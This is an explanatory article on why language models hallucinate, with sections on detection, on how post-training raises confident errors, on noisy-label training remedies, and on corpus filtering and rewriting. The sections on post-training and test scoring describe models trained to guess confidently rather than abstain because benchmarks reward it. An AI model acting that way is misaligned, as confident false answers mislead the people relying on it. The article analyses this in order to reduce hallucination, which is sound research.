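Hard questions could produce both false intermediate facts and wrong final answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They plotted the accuracy of attempts with a false fact against the accuracy of attempts without one. If false facts made no difference, the fitted line should have a slope of 1, but the slopes were 0.84 and 0.86. Some of that shortfall may be a statistical artefact, because a question could have as few as ten attempts of each kind, and random variation in the accuracy on the horizontal axis flattens the line. Within a question, a false fact therefore probably has a much smaller effect than the table suggests.

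*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that a model's earlier output causes later errors, and that this snowballing gets stronger as models grow. If so, larger models could make fewer initial mistakes, but each one could lead to more later errors.

### Looking for errors in samples and layers

Researchers have also used the model's probabilities to detect or prevent errors without checking any outside source. *Semantic entropy*, the method behind the research on confabulations, has a model answer the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If a share $p_c$ of the answers falls into group $c$, the entropy is

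$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Entropy is 0 when all the answers agree and rises as they spread out. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, as in the Australian example, it is 1.03. It is the same whether Canberra or Sydney is the top answer, so it shows that the model is uncertain but not which answer is right.

A falsehood that a model repeats every time has an entropy of 0, so entropy-based detection has a serious weakness with popular misconceptions and with the confident errors of post-trained models. Most of these confident errors recurred when Huang and colleagues sampled again at moderate temperatures.

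Raising the temperature to get more varied answers does not reliably improve hallucination detection. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tested detectors at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. At higher temperatures, fewer questions had answers that all meant the same thing, but some of the added variety was unrelated to hallucination. The detectors did not become consistently better at separating true answers from false ones.

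*Layer-contrast decoding*, introduced in 2023 in a method called DoLa, tries to prevent errors instead. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. The method calculates probabilities for the next word from an early layer as well as the last one, and favours words whose probability rises between the two. If Sydney goes from 40% to 45% and Canberra from 10% to 40%, greedy decoding chooses Sydney, but layer-contrast decoding chooses Canberra because its probability has quadrupled.

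This works if the later layers contribute the correct fact. If the model has learned a false answer and the later layers contribute that instead, the same calculation makes the error more likely.

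## Measuring what post-training and test scoring add

Changing the decoding method does little to prevent a false answer when the model gives it nearly all of the probability. Base models seldom give a false answer that much probability, but post-trained models often do. Researchers measure what post-training contributes by comparing a base model with its post-trained version. Both versions share the same pretraining data, so noise in that data cannot by itself explain the difference.

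That noise can still contribute to the difference. Suppose a base model gives the bridge's wrong opening year a probability of 70%, matching the share of its training pages that state that year, and post-training raises this to 95%. Sampled answers are then wrong 25 percentage points more often. Undoing the post-training would remove these extra errors, but correcting the pages would probably remove them too, because post-training would then strengthen the right year.

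Post-training can also reduce the effect of noise. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that common post-training methods reduce conspiracy theories and popular misconceptions in a model's output. Comparing the model before and after post-training measures only the net effect.

### Errors before and after post-training

The five pairs of models in *The Alignment Paradox* had roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues took their questions from PopQA and from TriviaQA, a collection of questions written by trivia enthusiasts. Every model used greedy decoding, so unlucky sampling can't explain the wrong answers.

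The researchers called an answer confident if the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities was at least 0.95. Longer answers can meet this standard with a lower overall probability. At a mean of 0.95, a three-token answer has an overall probability of 86%, and a ten-token answer has 60%.

| Model | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Change in all wrong answers |
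|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% → 25% | +22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% → 26% | +14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% → 11% | +22% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% → 11% | +24% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% → 23% | +17% |

The total number of wrong answers rose much less than the number of confident errors. If we replace the clean model with the base model in the formula for the attributable share, post-training accounts for 90% to 97% of the confident errors but only 13% to 19% of all wrong answers. It mostly raised the models' confidence on questions they were already getting wrong.

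The exact figures are unreliable. The paper gives three different counts of confident errors for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B: 23, 38 and 63. A separate breakdown by question set shows accuracy rising after post-training, with 17% to 20% fewer wrong answers in total. Every version of the figures shows confident errors increasing about tenfold or more, so that finding is reasonably secure. It remains unclear whether these models gave more or fewer wrong answers overall.

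The grading also had no category for abstention, so "I don't know" would have counted as wrong. This matters less for the confident errors, because two annotators checked 500 of them and confirmed that 493 were false.

Part of the increase depends on how the question is presented. Post-trained models usually receive questions in a chat format, with special markers around the user's message. Huang and colleagues also gave three of them the questions as plain text:

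| Model | Base | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, plain text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

When prompted in plain text, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so the chat format is not the whole cause of the increase. In Huang and colleagues' counts, removing the format eliminated 49% of the increase for Mistral-7B, 66% for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B. These figures do not support their claim that most of the increase comes from changes in the weights that operate without the format. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the base models' prompt included two worked examples that the plain-text prompt lacked. A model learns to respond to the chat format during post-training, so post-training presumably caused both the part of the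 increase that depends on the format and the part that does not.

### Where the extra confidence comes from

Some developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of post-training, so researchers can see when the confident errors appear. Huang and colleagues tested the copies from Tülu 3, an open project that post-trained Llama 3.1 8B in three stages. The stages were supervised fine-tuning, then *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses with one marked as better, and finally reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can verify.

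| Model | Confident errors | Confident correct answers, as a share of all questions | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base | 63 | 6.5% | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 13.3% | 8% |
| After DPO | 621 | 21.3% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 852 | 24.6% | 13% |

Each stage made the model generally more confident and made its confidence less predictive of whether it was correct. The paper attributes the first increase in confidence to cross-entropy loss, which rewards concentrating probability on a single answer. But pretraining uses the same loss, so the difference may come from the data, since fine-tuning examples tend to follow a question with a definite answer, while the text of a web page can continue in many ways.

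The explanation for DPO is more convincing. Its loss for one pair of responses is

$$-\ln \sigma(\beta \Delta), \quad \text{where } \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\Delta$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how far training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss is 0.69 when $\beta\Delta$ is 0, 0.13 when it is 2, and 0.02 when it is 4. Because the loss never reaches zero, training keeps increasing $\Delta$, even if the model has stored no information that favours either response.

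Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B repeatedly on 3,000 preference pairs. Confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass to 2,409 after eight, then fell to 2,137 after ten. Accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8% between the first and eighth passes.

In a second family of models, based on Mistral-7B, the comparison depended heavily on how confidence was measured. With a confidence threshold of 0.95, the model made 13 confident errors after supervised fine-tuning, against 186 for its base model. The fine-tuned model answered in full sentences, and words such as "the" and "official" lowered the average probability. When the researchers reduced the threshold to 0.80, the fine-tuned model made slightly more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341.

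#### Do the confident errors come from false pages?

The confident errors were also stable. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 of them from two post-trained models and had the models answer each question ten more times. At a temperature of 0.7, the same false answer came back in 68.4% of cases for Mistral-7B and 72.3% for Qwen3-8B, while the correct answer appeared in 7% and 6%, respectively. At a temperature of 1, the false answer came back in 44% and 50% of cases.

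A misconception learned from many web pages would be stable in the same way, so these results do not rule out noisy data. Other details point towards missing knowledge. One confident error was that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*, a claim that hardly anyone is likely to have written. The researchers also ranked every possible first token by probability to see where the first token of the correct answer fell. On PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, the correct token's median rank was 42nd for Mistral-7B and 16th for Qwen3-8B. On TriviaQA, it was 6th and 5th.

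The models therefore seem to have known little about the obscure subjects. On better-known subjects, the true answer was often close behind the false one, which could mean that the models failed to recall the truth or that a popular false answer interfered. Nobody searched the pretraining text for the false answers, so the share that came from it is unknown. All the models are small by current standards, although the problem was no milder in Qwen3-14B than in Qwen3-8B.

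### True facts that act like label noise

Post-training can teach a model to hallucinate even if every example is true. Suppose the fine-tuning data include the question "Where was horse racing's 1988 Breeders' Cup held?" and the correct answer, Churchill Downs. If the model learned this fact in pretraining, the example trains it to retrieve what it learned. If it never learned the fact, it has no stored answer to retrieve, and such examples may instead teach it to answer unfamiliar questions with a specific, plausible name.

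The label is correct about the racecourse, but it is the wrong training example for this model, which should answer "I don't know". The same example can therefore be clean data for one model and noise for another. The opposite mismatch, labeling a question "I don't know" when the model has stored the answer, trains the model to withhold that answer.

Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested this with two LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each model answered the training questions from TriviaQA. When a model was right, the correct answer went into its fine-tuning data, and when it was wrong, "I don't know" went in. The researchers then fine-tuned the smaller model on its own data or on the larger model's data, which contained facts that only the larger model knew. They tested both versions on 17,524 new questions after one to five passes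 through the data. These are the averages:

| Response | Fine-tuned on its own data | Fine-tuned on the larger model's data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | 7,043 | 7,830 |
| Wrong | 704 | 1,491 |
| "I don't know" | 9,777 | 8,202 |

Wrong answers more than doubled. (Wee and Baghdadi report an average increase of 125%, weighting the five comparisons equally.) Using the matched data would remove 53% of the second version's wrong answers. Very few of these can have come from false statements in the fine-tuning data, because the answer key contained only a few mistakes.

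The experiment has an important weakness, which the researchers partly acknowledge. The larger model knew more, so its data contained fewer examples of "I don't know", and the smaller model may have learned to abstain less often as a result. A better control would keep the number of these examples the same and change only which questions they belong to. The results look like a shift in the threshold for answering, since about 91% of the first version's answers were correct but only half of the second version's additional answers were.

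According to Kalai and colleagues, a 2024 study led by Zorik Gekhman found that fine-tuning on new information can lower the hallucination rate at first and raise it later. Similarly, image classifiers trained on noisy labels learn general patterns before they memorise the wrong labels. If the analogy holds, a language model would first learn how to answer questions and only later pick up the habit of answering unfamiliar ones.

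The second fine-tuned model gave more correct answers than the first, 44.7% against 40.2%, so it scores higher on any test that counts only correct answers. If the test subtracts a point for each wrong answer, the two models tie.

### Why tests may reward guessing

The argument by Kalai and colleagues that tests help hallucinations survive post-training has three premises:

1. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know".
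2. Under that scoring, guessing produces a higher expected score than abstaining.
3. Developers optimise their models for those tests.

If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average. Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 10% of them right, and scores 64, but makes 36 false statements. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, the expected score for a guess becomes $p - (1-p)$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 50%.

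This explains why a model would answer, but it doesn't fully explain why the answer sounds certain. If the grader accepts hedged answers, "Perhaps 30 September, but I'm not sure" could earn the same point as "30 September". Something else must favour the confident version, such as raters who prefer it or test instructions to give only the answer.

#### How current tests treat abstention

Whether most tests give no credit for abstaining depends on how one counts them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, combines nine tests into a widely used index. As Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains, only one of them, AA-Omniscience, explicitly rewards a model for declining to answer. It asks factual questions about fields such as law, health and software, and measures both accuracy and a *hallucination rate*:

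$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partly correct answers} + \text{abstentions}}$$

The denominator is all the questions that the model did not answer correctly. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave wrong answers to half of those questions, not that half of all its answers were false.

The hallucination rate has a weight of only 5% in the index, and accuracy on the same test has 10%, but the incentive to abstain is still strong. For the two models that know 60% of the answers, guessing on the rest gives an accuracy of 64% and a hallucination rate of 100%, which add 6.4 points to the 100-point index. Abstaining on the rest gives 60% and 0%, which add 11 points. Another test in the index, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 expert-level questions and a weight of 10%, and scores each answer as right or wrong. Guessing there with the same success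 would gain only 0.4 points.

Most of the remaining weight goes to tasks such as writing software or preparing documents, where abstaining is seldom useful. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced the test, Artificial Analysis agrees with Kalai and colleagues that ordinary scoring encourages models and their developers to attempt every question, but considers an attempt that might fail worthwhile in coding. The premise is therefore still true of most tests by number. For factual questions, this index now favours a model that abstains when it is unsure.

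#### Do developers optimise for the tests?

There is less direct evidence that developers' pursuit of test scores causes the guessing. The last stage of Tülu 3 resembles a test because the model is rewarded only for verifiably correct answers. Confident errors rose by 37% during that stage, but this increase accounted for only 231 of the 789 that appeared after pretraining. The other 71% came from supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which do not score answers this way.

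These figures test the argument only indirectly. Huang and colleagues measured confidence rather than whether the model answered or abstained, and their questions asked only for a name. Base models also guess before any tuning for tests, so test scoring can explain only why guessing persists.

### Models that know a similar amount but guess at different rates

AA-Omniscience allows a rough comparison between models that know a similar amount. Models with similar accuracy on it have very different hallucination rates. If noisy data caused most false answers, those rates would probably be fairly similar, because the models' developers rely on much the same public web.

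Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 68% of answers correct. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 46, so it answered 22% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 32% of questions it didn't answer correctly, is therefore about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, which implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, less than a quarter of Fable 5.1's percentage of wrong answers.

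Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but is less suitable for comparison. Its net score was not among the top three, which means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

If Fable 5.1 had abstained as readily as Carbon on the questions it failed to answer correctly, it would have given about 84% fewer false answers. This estimate is generous because a more cautious model would also have withheld some correct answers. Noisy data can also contribute to more than the remaining 16%, since a false answer can have more than one cause.

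Hallucination rates also differ widely between successive models from the same company. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four percentage points. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a 38-point fall from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 56% and 55% according to Artificial Analysis.

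The Gemini figures imply that an abstention or a partly correct answer replaced a wrong answer on about 16% of all questions. If Google had achieved this by replacing false pages with true ones, accuracy should have risen as well. Deleting false pages might have made the model less sure of its wrong answers, but changes to post-training are a simpler explanation. These comparisons are not controlled, because a new version may also differ in its pretraining data, size and how long it reasons before answering.

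Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy was strongly related to size among models with published weights, as expected if larger models store more facts, but size is a poor predictor of the hallucination rate. In the first results, from November 2025, a small model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, had the lowest hallucination rate, below 30%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more accurate than most models, but their hallucination rates were over three times as high as Haiku's. This difference suggests that developers largely determine the rate through post-training.

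The low rates also help limit how much noise could explain. Falsehoods that many pages repeat should mostly produce confident answers, which even a cautious model would give. Gemini 4 Carbon, which usually abstains when it lacks the right answer, was wrong on about 5% of all the questions. Widely repeated falsehoods can therefore explain few of its failures on this test. They could matter more for everyday subjects, where popular misconceptions are common. According to the accompanying paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), software generates the AA-Omniscience questions from reliable sources. Most of the questions concern specialised facts that few people write about, correctly or otherwise.

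## Choosing remedies that act during pretraining

A model that abstains more often gives fewer false answers, but it doesn't give more right ones. To get more right answers, developers have to change what the model learns, either by training differently on noisy text or by improving the text. Researchers have developed many ways to train image classifiers on mislabelled photographs. Since next-token prediction is also a classification problem, some of these methods might work for language models, but most of them work poorly on rare facts.

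### Correcting the loss for known error rates

Suppose annotators label 20% of dogs "cat" and 10% of cats "dog". Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, show that anyone who knows these two rates can cancel out the errors on average. They replace the ordinary loss $\ell$ with

$$\tilde\ell(y) = \frac{(1-\rho_{\bar y})\,\ell(y) - \rho_y\,\ell(\bar y)}{1-\rho_y-\rho_{\bar y}}$$

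where $y$ is the label on the photograph, $\bar y$ is the other label, and $\rho_y$ is the share of animals of type $y$ that annotators mislabel.

Take a photograph of a dog to which the classifier gives an 80% probability of "dog". The ordinary loss is 0.223 if the label is "dog" and 1.609 if it is "cat". The corrected losses are −0.173 and 1.807. Annotators label dogs correctly 80% of the time, so the average corrected loss is

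$$0.8 \times (-0.173) + 0.2 \times 1.807 = 0.223$$

which is the loss that the correct label would have given. The method requires the two error rates to add up to less than 1. On one artificial dataset, it was more than 88% accurate even with 40% of the labels wrong.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extend this to many classes. They put the error rates in a *noise transition matrix* $T$, whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an item of class $i$ gets the label $j$. Their "forward" correction multiplies the network's predictions by this matrix before comparing them with the noisy labels. To test it, they gave 60% of the images in certain classes the label of one similar class:

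| Images | Accuracy without correction | Corrected with the true rates | Corrected with estimated rates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST (digits) | 53.0% | 97.3% | 64.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 53.6% | 87.6% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 17.1% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

In the CIFAR-100 test, most of the labels in every class were wrong. With the true rates, the network did about as well as an ordinary one trained on clean labels (68.5%), but with estimated rates it did worse than with no correction.

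The estimation method explains why this might happen. For each class, it finds the image that a network trained on the noisy labels most confidently puts there, and assumes that the image really belongs to that class. But if 60% of otters are labelled "seal" and only 40% of seals are, the image most likely to be labelled "seal" is an otter. When most of the labels are wrong in the same way, it's impossible to tell from them alone which class is which.

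The bridge example has the same problem. Seventy pages give the same wrong year and thirty give the right one. Forward correction would lead the model to the right year if a developer specified that 70% of pages about this bridge replace the right year with that wrong one, but a developer who knew that would already know when the bridge opened.

Error rates in text also depend on context. "Sydney" is wrong after "The capital of Australia is" and right after "Australia's largest city is", so a single matrix of error rates cannot describe both cases. In *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that for a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the matrix at each position would have about 10 billion entries. They keep only the diagonal and learn it from a small amount of trusted text. They use it to adjust the output of a finished model rather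 than to correct for errors during pretraining.

### Losses that give surprising labels less weight

When the error rates are unknown, developers can choose a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. Cross-entropy is sensitive to them because its gradient contains a factor of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the label, so the least likely labels get the most weight. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) derives the same factor for next-token prediction, and notes that cross-entropy lowers the probability of competing tokens only because probabilities must add up to 1. In *PretrainRL*, Liu and colleagues add an explicit penalty for popular wrong answers, but this requires questions whose right answers are known.

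The *mean absolute error*, which here is $1 - p$, has no factor of $1/p$. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls a loss noise-tolerant if it leads to the same best classifier with noisy labels as with clean ones. It shows that mean absolute error is noise-tolerant, for example, when the errors are spread evenly over the $c - 1$ wrong classes and affect a share of labels below $(c-1)/c$. This limit is the same as in the voting calculation for random errors.

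The disadvantage is that networks learn slowly with it. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, trained a network on clean CIFAR-100 images. With the mean absolute error, its accuracy never exceeded 38.3% in 2,000 passes through the data. With cross-entropy, it reached 39.9% after seven. They propose a compromise:

$$\mathcal{L}_q = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

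This loss approaches cross-entropy as $q$ approaches 0 and equals the mean absolute error (in the form $1-p$) when $q$ is 1. It multiplies each label's cross-entropy gradient by $p^q$.

For a language model, this factor would penalise rare facts. Suppose a model has no information about a stranger's birthday and so gives the true date a probability of 1/365. With $q = 0.7$, the gradient from the one page that states the date is 1.6% of what it would be with cross-entropy. For a page that repeats a misconception to which the model already gives a probability of 70%, the figure is 78%.

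Given plenty of data, a language model that minimised the average of this loss would give each answer a probability proportional to $f^{1/(1-q)}$, where $f$ is the share of pages that give that answer. A model trained with cross-entropy would give the same probabilities at a temperature of $1-q$. With $q = 0.5$, the probability of the right year for the bridge would rise from 30% to 93% if the seventy wrong pages all named different years, but fall to 16% if they all named the same one. Developers can get the same effect by lowering the temperature after training, at least when the answer is a single token, and they can raise it again if they want more varied text.

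A stricter version of the loss ignores any label with a probability below a threshold, which Zhang and Sabuncu set at 0.5. This makes sense for photographs, which usually have one right label. But in the textbook example, none of the likely words after "So long and thanks for" reached 0.5, so training would ignore all of them.

*Label smoothing* changes the labels instead of the loss. *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) gives the formula

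$$\mathbf{y}^{LS} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{y} + \frac{\alpha}{L}\,\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ gives the observed label a weight of 1 and all others 0, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, and $L$ is the number of classes. For photographs of dogs and cats with $\alpha = 0.1$, the observed label gets a target of 95% and the other gets 5%, which makes the classifier less confident. The paper cites one study that found this helped with noisy labels and another that found it could hurt when there was a lot of noise. With 100,000 tokens, a page that gives Australia's capital as Sydney would still have a target of 90% for "Sydney" and only one in a million for "Canberra".

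### Dropping the examples with the highest loss

Another approach leaves out examples with high loss, on the assumption that a model which has learned the general pattern will have a high loss on wrong labels. *Co-teaching*, which Han, Yao and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains two networks. In each batch, each network picks the examples on which its loss is lowest, and the other network trains on them. The share of examples left out rises gradually towards an estimate of the noise rate. The two networks make somewhat different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the errors that the other would keep.

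*Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) describes a similar method for text, called *loss truncation*. The model first trains on all the data, because an untrained model's losses are a poor guide to which examples are valid. The program then tracks recent losses and skips any example whose loss falls in a chosen top fraction of them, such as the highest 20%.

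Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, tested whether loss distinguishes noisy examples from clean ones in five collections of summaries and simplified texts. They counted an example as noisy if it contained a name, date, number or similar detail that was missing from the source text. Before fine-tuning, noisy examples did not have higher losses than clean ones. After one pass through the data they did, but the losses overlapped too much for any cutoff to separate the two groups well. Loss truncation, which drops high-loss examples during training, reduced the share of outputs with unsupported details from 69% to 43% on medical summaries, but only from 77% to 73% on one-line summaries of BBC news.

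Most words in a summary are not names or numbers, and these words largely determined the total loss. Flores and Cohan therefore tried a cutoff based only on the loss for names, dates and similar details. On the medical summaries, the share with unsupported details fell further, to 21%. But a standard measure of overlap with the reference summaries also fell, from 45 to 22, so some of the improvement may have come from leaving out useful content. On the BBC summaries, the share with unsupported details was 76%, slightly worse than with the old cutoff.

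A summariser can check a name against the article, but pretraining usually provides no source to check against. High loss doesn't reliably indicate a false statement either. If a model gives every date an equal chance, the date in "The dentist was born on 3 May" has a loss of 5.9 whether it is true or false. In the bridge example, a model that matches the frequencies in the pages has a loss of 0.36 on the wrong year and 1.20 on the right one, so dropping high-loss pages would remove the thirty accurate pages first.

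### Why a model has to memorise one-off statements

Vitaly Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why ignoring unusual examples can lower accuracy. Many datasets have a *long tail*, meaning that rare cases together make up a large part of the data. An example that appears once could be an error or the only example of a rare case that will come up again, and the learning program has no way to distinguish the two. Feldman proves that when the tail is long enough, a program has to memorise such examples to come close to the best possible accuracy, even though it will also memorise some errors.

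Turing's method for estimating the missing mass also roughly shows how much a model would lose by ignoring one-off statements. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 60 people have exactly two mentions each. If we hide one mention at random, there is a 12% chance that it belongs to one of these 60 people, whose birthday then appears exactly once in the rest. So about 12% of future questions from the same sources will concern someone whose birthday the corpus mentions once, and the model would have no basis for answering them.

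Suppose a training set contains 100 rare statements, each about a different person, and 5 are false. In this example, the model learns every statement it trains on, no other text covers these people, and a guess is always wrong. A filter that dropped 20 statements without regard to truth would remove, on average, 1 false statement and 19 true ones. A much better filter might remove 4 false statements and 10 true ones.

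| Training data | Right answers | False answers if the model guesses | False answers if it abstains |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 100 statements | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 dropped by the uninformed filter | 76 | 24 | 4 |
| 14 dropped by the better filter | 85 | 15 | 1 |
| All 100 dropped | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Even the better filter triples the number of false answers if the model guesses. No filter can reduce the number in this example, because when a false statement is removed from its training data, the model makes up another false answer. Deletion helps only if the model then abstains or learns the truth from other text, so the value of removing errors during pretraining depends partly on post-training.

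### Early stopping and finding mislabelled items

Image classifiers tend to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels, so developers can stop training before memorisation begins. *Early-learning regularisation*, from a 2020 paper by Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues, uses the same effect without stopping training early. It keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each training example and adds a term to the loss that pulls new predictions towards that average. If the network classified a photograph as a dog early in training, the label "cat" has less influence on its later predictions.

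The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a related method, *label refurbishment*, which trains on a mixture of the given label and the network's own prediction. The method made little difference in the comparisons by Patrini and colleagues. With 60% noise in the affected classes of CIFAR-10, one network's accuracy was 57.6% with ordinary training and about 58% with each of two versions of the method.

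Averaging a model's past predictions and stopping training early are a poor fit for pretraining. A model trains on most documents only once or a few times, so there are few past predictions to average. Language models also learn facts about individuals late in training, whereas an image classifier learns what dogs look like early, so stopping early would mostly leave a language model with general patterns. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) found that models trained on invented biographies needed to encounter each fact about 1,000 times to reach their maximum storage of roughly 2 bits per parameter. With 100 encounters, they stored about half as much.

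*Confident learning*, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang introduced in 2019, looks for wrong labels in a dataset. A classifier predicts the labels in each part of the data after training on the other parts. For each class, the method averages the probability that the classifier gives to that class across the items labelled with it. If a photograph labelled "cat" gets a probability for "dog" above the average for dogs, it counts as a likely mislabelled dog. These counts are also used to estimate how often annotators confuse each pair of classes. The method assumes that the chance of confusion depends on the true class rather than on the particular photograph.

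If a fact has ten mentions, a language model trained on nine of them could provide good grounds for doubting the tenth if it disagreed. But an isolated error does little harm when a fact is mentioned that often. If the corpus mentions a fact only once, a model trained on the rest of the corpus has no training data on that fact and can't be used to check it. If most mentions share the same error, the method is likely to flag the correct ones.

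A small amount of trusted data can help more than any of these techniques. Patrini and colleagues tested their correction on a million photographs of clothing with noisy labels. Their network was 68.9% accurate with ordinary training and 69.8% with forward correction. Training on just 50,000 photographs with clean labels gave 75.2%, and training on the noisy million with correction, then on the clean 50,000, gave 80.4%. They did not test this sequence without the correction, so it is unclear how much the correction contributed. Developers of language models can do something similar by saving their most reliable text for the end of pretraining. This should help most with facts that the reliable text covers.

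### Filtering and fact-checking the corpus

Developers can change the training data rather than the training method. The usual quality filters remove gibberish, advertisements and badly written pages, but not well-written falsehoods. They may also remove a badly formatted page that is the only source for somebody's birthday.

Fact-checking targets false statements directly, but when errors are rare, it can remove more true statements than false ones. Suppose 2% of a million statements are false, and an automatic checker catches half of these while wrongly flagging 2% of the true ones. It flags 10,000 false statements and 19,600 true ones. Deleting everything it flags reduces the error rate from 2% to about 1%, but removes nearly two true statements for every false one. The wrongly flagged statements may well be concentrated among obscure facts, since those are hardest to check.

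Correcting a statement is safer than deleting it, but the checker has to find the right answer in a reliable source. A checker that relies only on what another language model has learned may replace a rare truth with a common falsehood. Fact-checking is probably best used on misconceptions, outdated laws and retracted studies, because each can affect many pages and usually has a good source for the correct version.

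### Removing copies and rewriting pages

Deduplication can help with false statements that websites copy from one another. Suppose nine independent pages give the right date for a battle, and twenty other pages carry the same article with a wrong one, so the wrong date has 69% of the mentions. If the developers keep only one copy of the article, the wrong date's share falls to 10%. But programs that compare the wording of pages will not catch a misconception that twenty people have each explained in their own words.

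Deduplication also removes repetitions of true statements. Miao and Kearns argue against deduplicating everything, because repeating a few examples reduced hallucination in some of their models. But exact copies may not be the best way to repeat a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li cite their earlier finding that models trained on one fixed biography per person could complete the text but answer almost no questions about it, even after fine-tuning on questions about other people. Models trained on many differently worded biographies of each person could answer the questions.

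This suggests replacing copies with new versions of the same page. In one experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li had Llama 2 write 40 biographies of each fictional person. Llama 2 added irrelevant and sometimes invented details, but models trained on these biographies stored only slightly less knowledge per parameter than models trained on clean ones. The invented details may have done little harm partly because they differed from one version to the next, while the original facts stayed the same.

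An error on the original page is more serious, because it would appear in all 40 versions. If developers rewrote all 100 rare statements in the earlier example, the model would learn all of them better, including the 5 false ones.

*Recycling the Web* (2025) measured the effect of rewriting on factual tests. It compared models trained on the best 10% of a collection of web text with models that also trained on rewritten pages:

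| Test | 3 billion parameters, web text only | With rewritten text | 7 billion parameters, web text only | With rewritten text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *TruthfulQA*, one true answer | 18.5% | 21.3% | 23.4% | 26.6% |
| *TruthfulQA*, several true answers | 32.4% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 40.6% |
| World knowledge | 44.0% | 45.7% | 51.3% | 54.3% |

All six scores improved, which is encouraging because these tests measure factual accuracy more directly than most measures of data quality do. However, the *TruthfulQA* scores are low, and they are close to random guessing on the version with one true answer. The rewritten text was also added alongside the original pages, so any errors in those pages stayed in the corpus. The improvement may therefore come from more varied text, or from facts that the rewriting model added, rather than from fewer false statements.

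### Labelling documents by source

Readers take the source of a claim into account, but language models usually train on text without labels showing where it came from. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well models judge sources, points out that models have to rely mainly on superficial features of style. Putting a web address or another label at the start of each document would give them better information about its source.

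Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with what they call junk data. One-eighth of the training text was useful data, made up of biographies of a limited number of people, and each fact in it appeared 100 times during training. The other seven-eighths was drawn from biographies of 100 million people, so many that any given person was unlikely to appear even once. The researchers then measured how much the models stored per parameter.

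| Training data | Loss of capacity for useful facts |
|---|---:|
| Useful text only | None (the baseline) |
| With junk, 100 encounters | About 20 times less |
| With junk, 300 encounters | About 3 times less |
| With junk, 1,000 encounters | About 1.3 times less |
| With junk, 100 encounters, useful text labelled | About 2 times less |
| With junk, 300 encounters, useful text labelled | None |

The label was a single special token at the start of every useful biography. The training setup did not specify that this token marked useful text, so the model must have learned that from the data. When the junk consisted of many varied biographies of the same 1,000 people, it did no harm even without a label.

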